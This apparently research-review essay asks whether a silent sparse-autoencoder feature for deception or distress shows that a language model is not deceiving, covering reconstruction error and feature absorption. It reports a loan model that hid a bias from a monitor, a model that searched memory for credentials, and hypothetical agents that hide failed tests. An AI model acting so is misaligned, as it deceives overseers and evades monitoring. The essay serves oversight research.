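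| Smith and colleagues | The system acts because of the effect on someone's beliefs | Deception that the system plans in terms of that concept |
| Self-classification | The system represents its own act as deceptive | Deception in this sense, if the feature is sensitive |

The first premise gets easier to defend towards the bottom of the table, where it is close to true by definition, but the conclusion also gets weaker. A researcher who shows that a model never represented its act as deceptive hasn't shown that the model wasn't trying to mislead the user, let alone that the user wasn't misled.

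### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Even with a settled definition, it is hard to tell which acts meet it. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, and they borrow a scale from the study of animals to explain why. The scale runs from a stick insect, whose body fools predators, to an opossum, which plays dead by instinct when threatened, to a poker player, who bluffs to influence what an opponent believes.

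Intermediate cases are hard to judge. A dog might whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then play in the garden. It may have modelled its owner's beliefs, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a conditioned response.

Language models raise the same question. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Smith and colleagues think the model is probably carrying out a trained response, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. They are less sure about a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which got the bias past the monitor.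 It might have been planning to conceal information, or it might only have had a reflex to write more harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a reflex, because the training environment was so narrow, but say that finding out would take further investigation.

Roleplay makes labelling harder still. In one scenario from MASK, a test of whether models say what they believe, the model plays a secret service agent who knows about an incident at a secure facility and must answer the President's questions about a possible breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, and added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. MASK counts this as dishonest, but the stage directions suggest that the model was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who was most likely to send such prompts, it often named AI safety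 researchers.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have this effect, and simply asking the model to stop roleplaying almost always ended the MASK personas. The researchers conclude that the plain statement probably changed Gemini's belief about its own identity. If so, a silent "deception" feature would correctly indicate that the model wasn't being deceptive when it said it was Qwen, even though the answer was false and contradicted what the model says elsewhere.

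Strategic deception may still have an internal signature. Smith and colleagues think such deception is identifiable in principle, and recommend testing how a model's behaviour changes as its apparent beliefs about the situation change. But to measure a feature's sensitivity, researchers need to know whether each wrong answer was a deception or a reflex. If the feature stays silent when the Alice model answers wrongly, the silence is a miss if the answer was deceptive and correct if it was a reflex.

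Hopkins and colleagues ran into this problem with about 200,000 labelled examples they collected from 12 settings designed to make models lie. When another model checked the labels with full information about each case, about a quarter of them changed. In one setting, the researchers starred the correct options in a few worked examples, then starred a wrong answer. Some models chose the starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star. They may have been lying about their reasoning. Or the part of the computation that wrote the explanation may have had no access to the star's influence, in which case the models made up a reason but concealed nothing.

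They also fine-tuned models to answer whether they had just lied. On kinds of lie included in the training, the probability that the detector scored a random lie above a random truth rose from 0.60 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. On other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75. Training on factual lies didn't help with roleplay, but training on one kind of false claim of inability helped with another. One would expect these results if different lies had little in common internally. But the detectors may have learned the surface form of each setting and missed something common to all of them, so the results are only suggestive evidence against a single state of deceiving.

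### States that are not active at the moment

Even if a model does intend to deceive, that intention might not be active when a researcher looks. Philosophers distinguish occurrent states, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which persist even when inactive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. The thought rarely crosses his mind, but he believes it even when he is thinking about something else. Someone who scanned Harry's brain for thoughts about ties would usually find none.

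Occurrent and dispositional states can conflict. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) discusses people who sincerely affirm the intellectual equality of the races but often act and react as if they believed otherwise. By analogy, a model might actively represent itself as honest while having a standing tendency to mislead people about some topic.

A language model would store a standing tendency of this kind in its weights, which stay the same whatever the input. The tendency would affect the activations only when something in the text triggered it. A thousand transcripts about cooking in which every concerning feature was silent would provide almost no evidence about whether a model was disposed to lie about its own abilities.

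An intention formed during a conversation may also have no active representation at a particular token. For example, a model might decide in its reasoning to hide a failed test, then write a 300-token report. While it formats the headings, the plan doesn't affect what it writes next. When it reaches the sentence about test results, it can retrieve the decision from where it was made through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on information from earlier tokens.

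Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found that the emotion representations they studied in Claude Sonnet 4.5 track whichever emotion concept is relevant at the current token, and don't by themselves keep a lasting record of how any character feels. The model can still keep track of a character's emotions by attending to earlier tokens. If intentions work the same way, a researcher who examines only the final answer could easily miss one.

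The relevant layer can vary too. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) cites a finding that probes for truth work better at later layers as sentences become logically more complex. One plausible reason is that a model evaluates "A and B" only after it has evaluated A and B separately. Deceiving someone may likewise involve combining several simpler judgements, so an SAE at a fixed layer could be too early for some deceptions and too late for others.

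### Must a state that guides behaviour be encoded somewhere?

A defender of the first premise can reasonably reply that an intention that never affects the model's output is harmless, and that one that does affect it must leave some trace. This argument can be made almost exact. As Herrmann and Levinstein explain, a model's prediction of the next token depends only on the last layer's vector at the current token, so all the relevant information has to reach that vector. With the weights fixed, two different sets of probabilities for the next token require two different vectors. If an intention to deceive makes the model more likely to write "passed" than "failed", that vector must differ from what it would have been without the intention.

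This reply rules out a hidden intention that guides a model's words without affecting its activations, but it doesn't show that the difference in activations is a labelled concept. The last vector might differ only in favouring the word "passed", as it would in a model that believed the test had passed. The statement is a lie because of how it relates to other things the model has represented, such as the test's failure and what the user will conclude. The model could actively represent each of these without representing their combination as deception.

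Smith and colleagues use a chess program to show that behaviour can follow a pattern without any internal item corresponding to it. A discovered attack is a move that unblocks an attack by another piece. A program that searches through possible moves may make discovered attacks so often that its opponents learn to expect them. But it needn't contain anything that stands for a discovered attack, because the search can arrive at each one separately. A more extreme case is a huge lookup table of stored replies, some of which are lies. Nothing in the table would distinguish the lies from the rest. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work quite like either example.

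The reply is stronger for elaborate schemes. Smith and colleagues observe that the most sophisticated deception known in 2025 relied on written reasoning, and a model that writes out a plan to mislead someone will very probably represent the concept of deception. But a researcher can then read the plan, so the feature adds little. A silent "deception" feature would be most useful when the model has written nothing incriminating, but that is when there is least reason to expect the feature to fire, even if the model is deceiving someone.

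### When an encoding counts as a belief

Most definitions of deception also refer to what the deceiver believes, and it is unclear what a belief would be inside a language model. On one influential view, a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it helps predict its behaviour. Smith and colleagues adopt this view and note that an explicit internal representation may then be sufficient for a belief but isn't necessary. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that beliefs in general may not need such representations. They still look for them in language models because behavioural evidence is limited and researchers have complete access to the models' internals.

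They propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it should usually be right about questions where the model can be expected to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it should give the same verdict on a sentence and its paraphrase, and opposite verdicts on a sentence and its negation.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it should work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
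- **Use:** the model should rely on it when deciding what to write, so that altering it changes the output in the way a changed belief would.

High accuracy alone is weak evidence that a probe detects a model's beliefs. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that had seemed to do so accurately. The test sentences had included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, adding negated sentences reduced accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something other than belief that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

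Uniformity matters most for an argument from silence. Other researchers have found that the direction representing truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track truth piecemeal, and so have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them. The same could be true of deception. A feature might meet all the other criteria for lies about test results and still have no connection to lies about the model's own abilities. Its silence would then be informative about whether the model was lying about test results, but nearly worthless for detecting lies about its abilities.

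How a model uses a feature can be hard to interpret. In the episode where Claude Mythos Preview searched a process's memory for credentials, Anthropic artificially strengthened and weakened a feature for unsafe and risky code. Weakening it led the model to pursue the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also made the search less likely, because the model more often refused to go on. The feature seems to represent a warning as well as the risky act, so although it affects the model's behaviour, its strength doesn't simply indicate whether the model is misbehaving.

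### A silent "distress" feature

The distinction between concept and state matters at least as much for feelings. A doctor reading about chest pain uses the concept of pain without being in pain, and a newborn can be in pain before it has the concept. A feature labelled "distress" could track the concept of distress, a functional state that makes a model behave as a distressed person would, or an unpleasant experience.

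The most detailed evidence comes from the emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues, which are directions in activation space built from labelled examples rather than SAE features. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. The vectors activate in situations that only imply an emotion, and they influence behaviour. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model considered an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on a scale like the one used for chess players, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

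How much these vectors represent is disputed. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated part of the work with averaged word vectors, which reflect how words are used but involve no model reading the story. This crude method picked the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, against 8.3% for a uniform guess, even though the writer had been forbidden to name the emotion. Reading an emotion from activations is therefore weak evidence that the model has more than word associations. The experiments in which adding a vector changed the model's preferences are harder to explain by word associations alone.

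*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes the evidence as being about emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, objects that emotions in animals and people reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, while the vectors change a model's output without doing this.

If a "distress" feature tracks the concept, its inactivity mainly shows that distress isn't relevant to the text at that point. In Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, the emotion vectors apply to any character in the text, including the user. In one answer about its own nature, the model wrote of "something that functions like resistance" and added that it was not exactly distress. Another model rated the answer as expressing almost no distress, but the activations of vectors for depression were two standard deviations above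 their average. These vectors seem to have responded to what the model was describing.

A silent feature can still be some evidence about a model's functional state. When a broken tool returned nothing over 847 attempts, the "frustrated" vector peaked early, the "desperate" vector gradually rose, and the model wrote code comments such as "This is getting desperate". If similar vectors stayed low through another long run of failures, that would be a reason to doubt that the model was in the same functional state. The reason would be weaker if the model wrote nothing emotional in that run, because the emotional words in the first run could themselves have activated the concept.

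Whether the model has subjective experience is a separate question. Sofroniew and colleagues say that functional emotions don't imply any, and Anthropic doesn't treat readings from the vectors as evidence for or against it. If a "distress" feature is equally likely to fire whether or not the model is suffering, neither its firing nor its silence is evidence about suffering. But if its silence is evidence against suffering, its firing must be at least weak evidence for it.

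## What the dictionary leaves out

Even if a model's intention to deceive appears in the activations an SAE reads, the argument from silence still depends on its second premise, that the dictionary has a feature for that intention. Training doesn't guarantee this, because an SAE has a limited number of features and never reproduces the activations exactly.

### A concept in the error term

Every activation vector splits into two parts:

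a = â + ε

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs a model's activation as â, leaving a reconstruction error ε. If a concept is represented entirely in ε, no feature fires for it, so the list of active features is the same whether or not the concept is present.

Imagine a model whose activation vectors have only three numbers. An SAE has learned one feature for software testing, along the first number, and one for formal reports, along the second. The model uses the third number to represent that it is hiding something from the reader, and the dictionary has no feature for this. At one token (ignoring the slight shrinkage that the sparsity penalty causes) the values are:

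a = (6, 3, 2)

â = (6, 3, 0)

ε = (0, 0, 2)

The squared length of *a* is 36 + 9 + 4 = 49, and the SAE reproduces 45 of that, or 92%. The two features would take the same values at an honest token with activations (6, 3, 0). Their pattern is equally probable in both cases, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence. A linear probe that reads the third number, with a cutoff of 1, distinguishes the two tokens, and it works equally well on *a* and on ε.

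Real SAEs often leave out more than 8%. The dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues left out up to 35%, which is more than enough to contain a concept that takes up only a small part of the vector.

### Things the model knows and the dictionary lacks

To show that a dictionary is missing a feature, researchers need a concept that the model demonstrably has. Templeton and colleagues used the boroughs of London. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them and name tens of streets in many of them. They then searched their dictionaries for matching features. For such searches, they gave the model a short prompt naming the concept, took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token, and had a language model describe each one. A human judged whether any description singled out the concept. Even in the dictionary of 34 million features, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs,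 leaving roughly 13 of the 32 without one.

This method would miss a borough feature that ranked sixth or had a poor description, but a researcher who relies on labels could easily miss it too.

A concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The information is then in â and not in ε, but a researcher looking for a feature labelled "New York City" would not see one activate.

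Refusals seem to work this way in the model studied in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026). Its dictionary of 32,768 features splits refusal into several features for style, including hedging, polite phrasing, officialese and apology. It has no marker for confabulation, or making up an answer. In the boroughs example, the model's answers proved that it had the concept, but there is no such proof here, and a small model may well make things up without representing that it is doing so. The missing feature alone can't show whether the model lacks the concept or the dictionary fails to capture it.

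This is easier to settle in board games, because anyone can check where the pieces are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes tests on a model that learned chess from transcripts of games. Linear probes scored 0.98 out of 1 at reading the state of the board from the model's activations. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 on how well single features picked out the same properties, so the model represented a lot that the features didn't show. Part of the shortfall may come from features that exist but fire unreliably, which would be a failure of the third premise instead of the second.

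An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still have such gaps. The survey also reports that Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, then trained SAEs with 3,200 features, enough for one per direction. When some directions were much more common than others, two popular SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but closely matched only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. When all directions were equally common, one type of SAE recovered 99.9% of them and another recovered 0.03%. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for such failures: the loss rewards an SAE for reproducing activations, whether or not it recovers the features that produced them.

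### Why rare concepts go missing

The loss function also explains why rare concepts are the likeliest to be missing. Suppose a concept appears on a fraction *q* of tokens, and each time contributes an amount *p* along a direction that no other feature covers. Without a feature, it adds p² to the squared error whenever it appears. With its own feature, at the optimal value of p − λ/2, it adds λ²/4 in squared error and λ(p − λ/2) in penalty. The feature therefore saves

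p² − λ²/4 − λ(p − λ/2) = (p − λ/2)²

per appearance, or q(p − λ/2)² per token on average. A concept that appears on one token in 1,000 is worth 10,000 times as much to the SAE as an equally strong one that appears on one token in 10 million. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, training will favour the common one.

Templeton and colleagues looked for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They found that a dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features (those that ever fire). Their largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so its threshold was roughly one appearance in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

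Deception in general is common in novels, news and history, so a large dictionary will very probably have features for it. Deception in agentic work, where a model uses tools to carry out long tasks, can involve much more specific concepts, such as leaving a workaround out of a report to the user. Suppose that one agent transcript in 10,000 contains such a cover-up, that the average transcript has 50,000 tokens, and that the concept is active on 10 tokens in a transcript with a cover-up. The concept then appears on one token in 50 million, which is below the threshold even for an SAE trained only on agent transcripts. If agent transcripts made up 1% of the SAE's training text, the concept would appear on one token in 5 billion.

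The threshold comes from concepts with one-word names and may not apply exactly to abstract ones. A general "deception" feature might also fire on the cover-up, which would make the lack of a specific feature matter less, but a researcher can't assume that it will fire.

Agentic work is also where developers most need to know what a model's output leaves out. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely and now focuses partly on detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words. The reasons include AI systems' attempts to cover up disallowed actions and models' growing ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning.

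Safety researchers sometimes use an SAE on text quite unlike its training text. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining documents. The researchers then applied it to chat conversations with further-trained versions of the model, so both the text and the model had changed. They still found features that control the misbehaviour they were studying. A dictionary can therefore find useful features under these conditions, but we can't tell from those features how many others it lacks.

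### What the error contains

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested whether ε is just noise, which would make it safe to ignore. The researchers ran SAEs for three open models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) on 300 passages of text, and used linear regression to predict the error from the original activations. The regressions explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size from token to token and, depending on the SAE, 15% to 72% of the error vector itself.

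Pure noise wouldn't be so predictable. The result suggests that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large regions of the activation space. Engels and colleagues think that unlearned features are more likely to be in the linearly predictable part of the error than in the rest, which they call nonlinear error. To check, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, against 59% for the nonlinear part, and its features were about five percentage points more interpretable. These differences are modest, so the split is only a rough guide to where missing concepts might be.

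Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text less well. Adding back either part improved its predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

The study also found that larger and smaller SAEs mostly have high reconstruction error on the same tokens. Checking whether a second dictionary for the same layer is also silent is therefore a weaker test, since two dictionaries that both reconstruct a passage badly may well be missing the same thing. Measuring the error at the tokens in question is more useful. A large error is a reason to distrust the silence, but a small one is only mildly reassuring, since a concept can fit into a few per cent of the vector.

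More recent work suggests that some of the error is dispensable. *ScopeSAE* (2026) introduces an SAE that prioritises directions that matter for predicting the next token. Adding back the part of the error along those directions reduced the model's loss by 0.111, so the SAE had discarded some useful information. The model did better without the rest of the error. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reproduce a model's typical behaviour, but rare events barely affect an average loss. If a hidden intention changes one word in 100,000, from "failed" to "passed", an SAE could discard it with almost no increase in loss.

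### Wider dictionaries, better text and probes

Widening the dictionary helps, but with diminishing returns. Templeton and colleagues found features for rarer concepts when they went from 1 million features to 34 million, but the proportion of dead features, which never fired, rose from 2% to 65%. The number of live features therefore grew only about 11-fold. Better training can reduce the proportion of dead features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a dictionary of 16 million features in which only 7% were dead.

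However, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) shows that larger SAEs use some of their live features for narrower or composite versions of concepts that smaller SAEs already had, rather than for missing concepts. In its tests on eight datasets, the best single feature didn't reliably become a better detector as the dictionary grew. Widening the dictionary can even make existing features less sensitive. Engels and colleagues found that as dictionaries grew, the nonlinear error in the middle layers stayed about the same at a fixed level of sparsity, so widening alone may never remove it.

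Another option is to train the SAE on text closer to its intended use. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) took SAEs trained on general text for a Gemma model and continued their training on chat conversations. The original and retrained versions preserved the model's predictions about equally well, so an overall score would not have shown that the retrained version better reconstructed the direction in activation space that represents refusal. The reconstruction's cosine similarity to the true direction was 0.86 in the original SAE and 0.98 in the retrained one, where 1 would be a perfect match. If the reconstruction has the best possible length, the share of squared length lost is one minus the square of the cosine, so the original SAE lost about 26% of the refusal direction's squared length and the retrained one about 4%.

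The same approach should help with deception by agents, but ordinary agent transcripts may contain too little of it. In the example above, the cover-up appeared on one token in 50 million. If developers added enough staged or previously detected cover-ups to put one in every 100 transcripts, it would appear on one token in 500,000, a frequency that existing dictionaries can easily capture. The SAE would then be more likely to learn the kinds of cover-up that developers already know about. It could still miss new kinds, which are the ones a silent feature would be most useful for ruling out.

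Researchers can also look for a concept in the error ε by training a linear probe on it with labelled examples. If the probe separates deceptive transcripts from honest ones, the features have left out something relevant. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives some reason to expect useful signals in the activations. It reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking in agents, and probes that detect it.

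A successful probe on ε doesn't prove that the dictionary lacks the feature. The sparsity penalty shrinks active features, and the amount lost also ends up in ε. A probe could detect a concept from that remainder even if the concept's feature fired normally, so a researcher should check the features as well. Probes can also succeed for reasons unrelated to what a model has learned. In the chess experiments, probes on an untrained network scored 0.89 at detecting castling rights, because these depend partly on how far the game has progressed.

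The bigger limitation is that a probe needs labelled examples of the state, which are hard to get for deception. A researcher with enough examples to train a reliable probe may as well probe the whole activation vector. Probing ε is then mainly useful for checking whether a silent SAE feature is reliable evidence that the state is absent.

### Reading the model's own neurons

Reconstruction error arises because an SAE only approximates the model. Studying the model's own neurons avoids this error. Each neuron in an MLP block adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, and these contributions add up to the block's whole output. This approach also needs no trained dictionary, so a concept can't go missing because it was too rare in an SAE's training text.

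Recent evidence suggests that neurons are easier to interpret individually than most researchers had long thought. Cammarata credits roughly 90% of neurons with one main function, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained, though the figures depend on how one treats weak activations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, used short descriptions of neurons to predict whether they would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.

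But even a complete set of neurons can lack one for a particular concept. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent something related to the fact. If deception works the same way, a researcher looking for a "deception" neuron would see nothing during a cover-up. The active neurons might instead represent test results, omissions and the reader's expectations, and they could all fire during honest work too.

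Labels are also a problem for neurons. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name John in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. As with SAE labels, a label's accuracy against random text is a poor test of sensitivity to deception. The forum author testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the related concern that findings about neurons depend on the prompts researchers try, while safety depends on unexpected behaviour on other prompts.

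Ignoring weak activations makes neurons easier to read, but it reintroduces a kind of error term. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in their model while increasing its loss by only 2.9%. As with *ScopeSAE*, a small average increase could hide the loss of something rare. Many neurons can also remain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that, per token, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

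Neurons also account only for what the MLP blocks write to the residual stream. Attention writes to it too, so it could carry a plan from an earlier token to a later one without activating any neuron at the later token that would reveal the plan. An SAE trained on the residual stream at least receives that information, even if it has no feature for it.

The best test so far of neurons as detectors used harmful text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches based on keywords or similarity, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. People can label harmful text by reading it, so it is a much easier target than an intention the model has not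 expressed.

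## Why a general feature stops firing on specific cases

A dictionary can contain a good "deception" feature that stays at zero during some deceptions. This would make the third premise of the argument from silence false, since that premise says the feature fires whenever the activations represent the state. The best-studied cause is feature absorption, in which a more specific feature takes over the general feature's contribution on certain inputs. Absorption results from training the SAE to be sparse, and it can happen even when the SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly.

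### Why one merged feature costs less than two

In a simple case, a general concept has direction *p* and a specific concept has direction *c*. The two directions are at right angles and each has length 1, and the specific concept occurs only with the general one. In the most studied example, *p* stands for "starts with S" and *c* for the word "short". The relevant part of the activation vector is *p* for most words that start with S and *p* + *c* for "short".

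An SAE with one feature for each direction can reproduce p + c by giving both features the value 1. The sparsity penalty is proportional to the sum of the values, which is

1 + 1 = 2

Now replace the specific feature's decoder column with the merged direction (p + c)/√2, which also has length 1. At a value of √2, this feature reproduces the same vector by itself:

√2 × (p + c)/√2 = p + c

The sum of the values is now √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is 29% lower, but only if the general feature stays at zero on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would contain *p* twice. Training therefore pushes the general feature towards zero whenever the specific concept is present, and leaves it active on every other word that starts with S.

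The encoder can easily produce this pattern, as Chanin and colleagues show in a proof. If the general feature's encoder row is p − c, its value is 1 when the vector is *p*. When the vector is p + c, its value is

(p − c) · (p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0

The feature's decoder column is still exactly *p*, and its top texts are still full of words that start with S. A researcher could not learn from either that the feature doesn't fire on "short".

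TopK SAEs limit how many features can be active instead of penalising the sum of their values. Merging lets another feature be active, which improves the reconstruction, so the incentive to merge is much the same. Chanin and colleagues also found a clear absorption pattern in a small TopK SAE.

### A toy model

Chanin and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial activations, built from four known directions in a 50-dimensional space, each representing one concept. One concept occurred with probability 0.25 and the other three with probability 0.05 each. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all four directions perfectly.

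The researchers then made one of the rarer concepts occur only alongside the common one, while keeping it in 5% of activations overall. After training, the common concept's feature fired only when that rarer concept was absent, and the rarer concept's feature had a decoder column that combined both concepts' directions. The SAE still learned the two independent concepts perfectly.

The common concept was present in 25% of activations, and its feature was silent in a fifth of those, so its overall sensitivity was 80%. That figure is an average of 100% when the common concept occurred without the rarer one and zero when the two occurred together. A researcher who measured 80% on a mixture of cases and relied on it for an absorbed case would be badly misled. With a sensitivity of zero and a false-positive rate of 1%, silence multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 1/0.99, or about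 1.01, so it is no evidence of absence.

The general feature goes completely silent only under fairly tidy conditions. When the researchers let the strength of the common concept vary slightly, its feature sometimes fired weakly even when both concepts were present: at 0.22 when the common concept was at full strength, 0.12 at a strength of 0.9, and zero at 0.75. In another variant, the rarer concept occurred by itself 5% of the time, and the common concept's feature fell only from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) similarly distinguishes a hard form, in which the specific concept switches the general feature off, from a soft form, in which the general feature gradually weakens as the specific concept becomes more active.

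A researcher who sets a high threshold will count weak firing as silence, so partial absorption can matter as much as complete absorption. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview used a high threshold, so it could easily miss a weakened feature.

### The missing S in "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by prompting Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, for the first letter of a word. Spelling suits this purpose because nobody disputes the right answer. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the word, then found the SAE feature whose encoder row best matched the probe.

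In an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 3, feature 6510 appeared to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, was 0.81, which implies that it fired on at least 68% of words that begin with S. It did not fire on "short", even though the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

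Feature 1085's decoder column has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to what feature 6510 adds.

The researchers then tested whether the model used this information. They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how far the model's raw score for the correct letter fell relative to the average for the wrong letters. Removing feature 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while removing any other feature had an effect well below 0.5. After they took the probe's direction out of feature 1085, removing the rest of it had no significant effect. The model's knowledge that "short" starts with S depended on the component of feature 1085 along that direction, as the derivation predicts.

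This case is unusual in that only the third premise fails. The model represented the letter and used it, the dictionary had a feature for it, and a researcher would have been watching the right feature.

Chanin and colleagues detected absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and a smaller number they trained themselves for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

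### How often absorption happens

To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate. For each letter, they:

1. find the main features for the letter, allowing for more than one in case the letter has split;
2. collect the words for which the probe identifies the letter but all the main features are at zero;
3. estimate the effect of removing each of the other features on those words;
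4. count a word as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0, and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's direction.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues expect it to underestimate absorption, because it leaves out words on which the main feature fires weakly and words on which several features share the absorption. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention has copied the letter to the position where the model answers, so removing a feature at the word has little effect.

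Karvonen and colleagues revised the metric for SAEBench to cover all these cases. They no longer remove features. They calculate how much each feature adds along the probe's direction, and score each word as

contribution of other features / (contribution of other features + contribution of main features)

This measure works at every layer and includes partial and shared absorption, but it is easy to misread because the main features can still fire when the score is above zero. If they contribute 3 units and the other features contribute 1, the score is 0.25. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, report a mean score of 66.1% for an existing SAE on the open model Mistral 7B, but complete absorption, with all the main features below the firing threshold, in only 17.0% of cases. The second figure matters more for an argument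 from silence because it limits the sensitivity of the letter features to about 83%, before counting misses with other causes.

The revised metric may also find absorption where there is none. In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, the blogger kubadvorak tested both metrics on whether a word is capitalised. The SAEBench version gave an absorption score of 0.12, compared with 0.03 for random directions, while the version based on removing features gave zero in two sizes of Gemma 2. A feature can point partly along the direction for capitalisation without the model using that feature to represent capitalisation. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that several other SAEBench metrics are noisy or misleading, but did not audit the absorption score because it tests for one specific fault.

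Absorption may explain only a minority of the cases where a feature fails to fire. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), 19% of the tokens that a letter's feature missed were cases of absorption. Sometimes the model itself represented the letter weakly, and some very sparse SAEs had no proper feature for the letter. Among Indonesian verbs beginning with *ber-* or *meN-* that the probe classified correctly and the main feature missed, 7 of 327 were absorbed. So an SAE design that eliminated absorption could still have features that miss many cases.

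The same work reports that about half the tokens that activated the absorbing features didn't begin with the letter in question, so the specific concepts weren't always contained in the general one. On this account, absorption happens where two concepts overlap, and the SAE uses the more specific one on the tokens they share. The derivation above shows that a strict hierarchy is enough to cause absorption, but many real cases apparently don't need one.

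### Sparser and denser SAEs

The reliability of a letter feature depends heavily on how many features the SAE allows to be active at once. Chanin and colleagues found that sparser SAEs, with few active features per token, tend to learn letter features with high precision and low sensitivity, while denser SAEs tend to do the reverse. F1, which balances the two, was highest at about 25 to 50 active features in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best number also varied by letter, and no SAE matched the linear probes.

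How often each letter occurs doesn't depend on the SAE, so the sparser SAEs' higher precision and lower sensitivity together imply a lower false-positive rate. A feature's firing is therefore stronger evidence in a sparser SAE, while its silence is stronger evidence in a denser one. Raising the threshold on a single feature likewise makes firing stronger evidence and silence weaker evidence.

Lowering the threshold can't undo complete absorption, because a completely absorbed feature has a value of exactly zero. A researcher would need a different SAE or a different way of reading this one.

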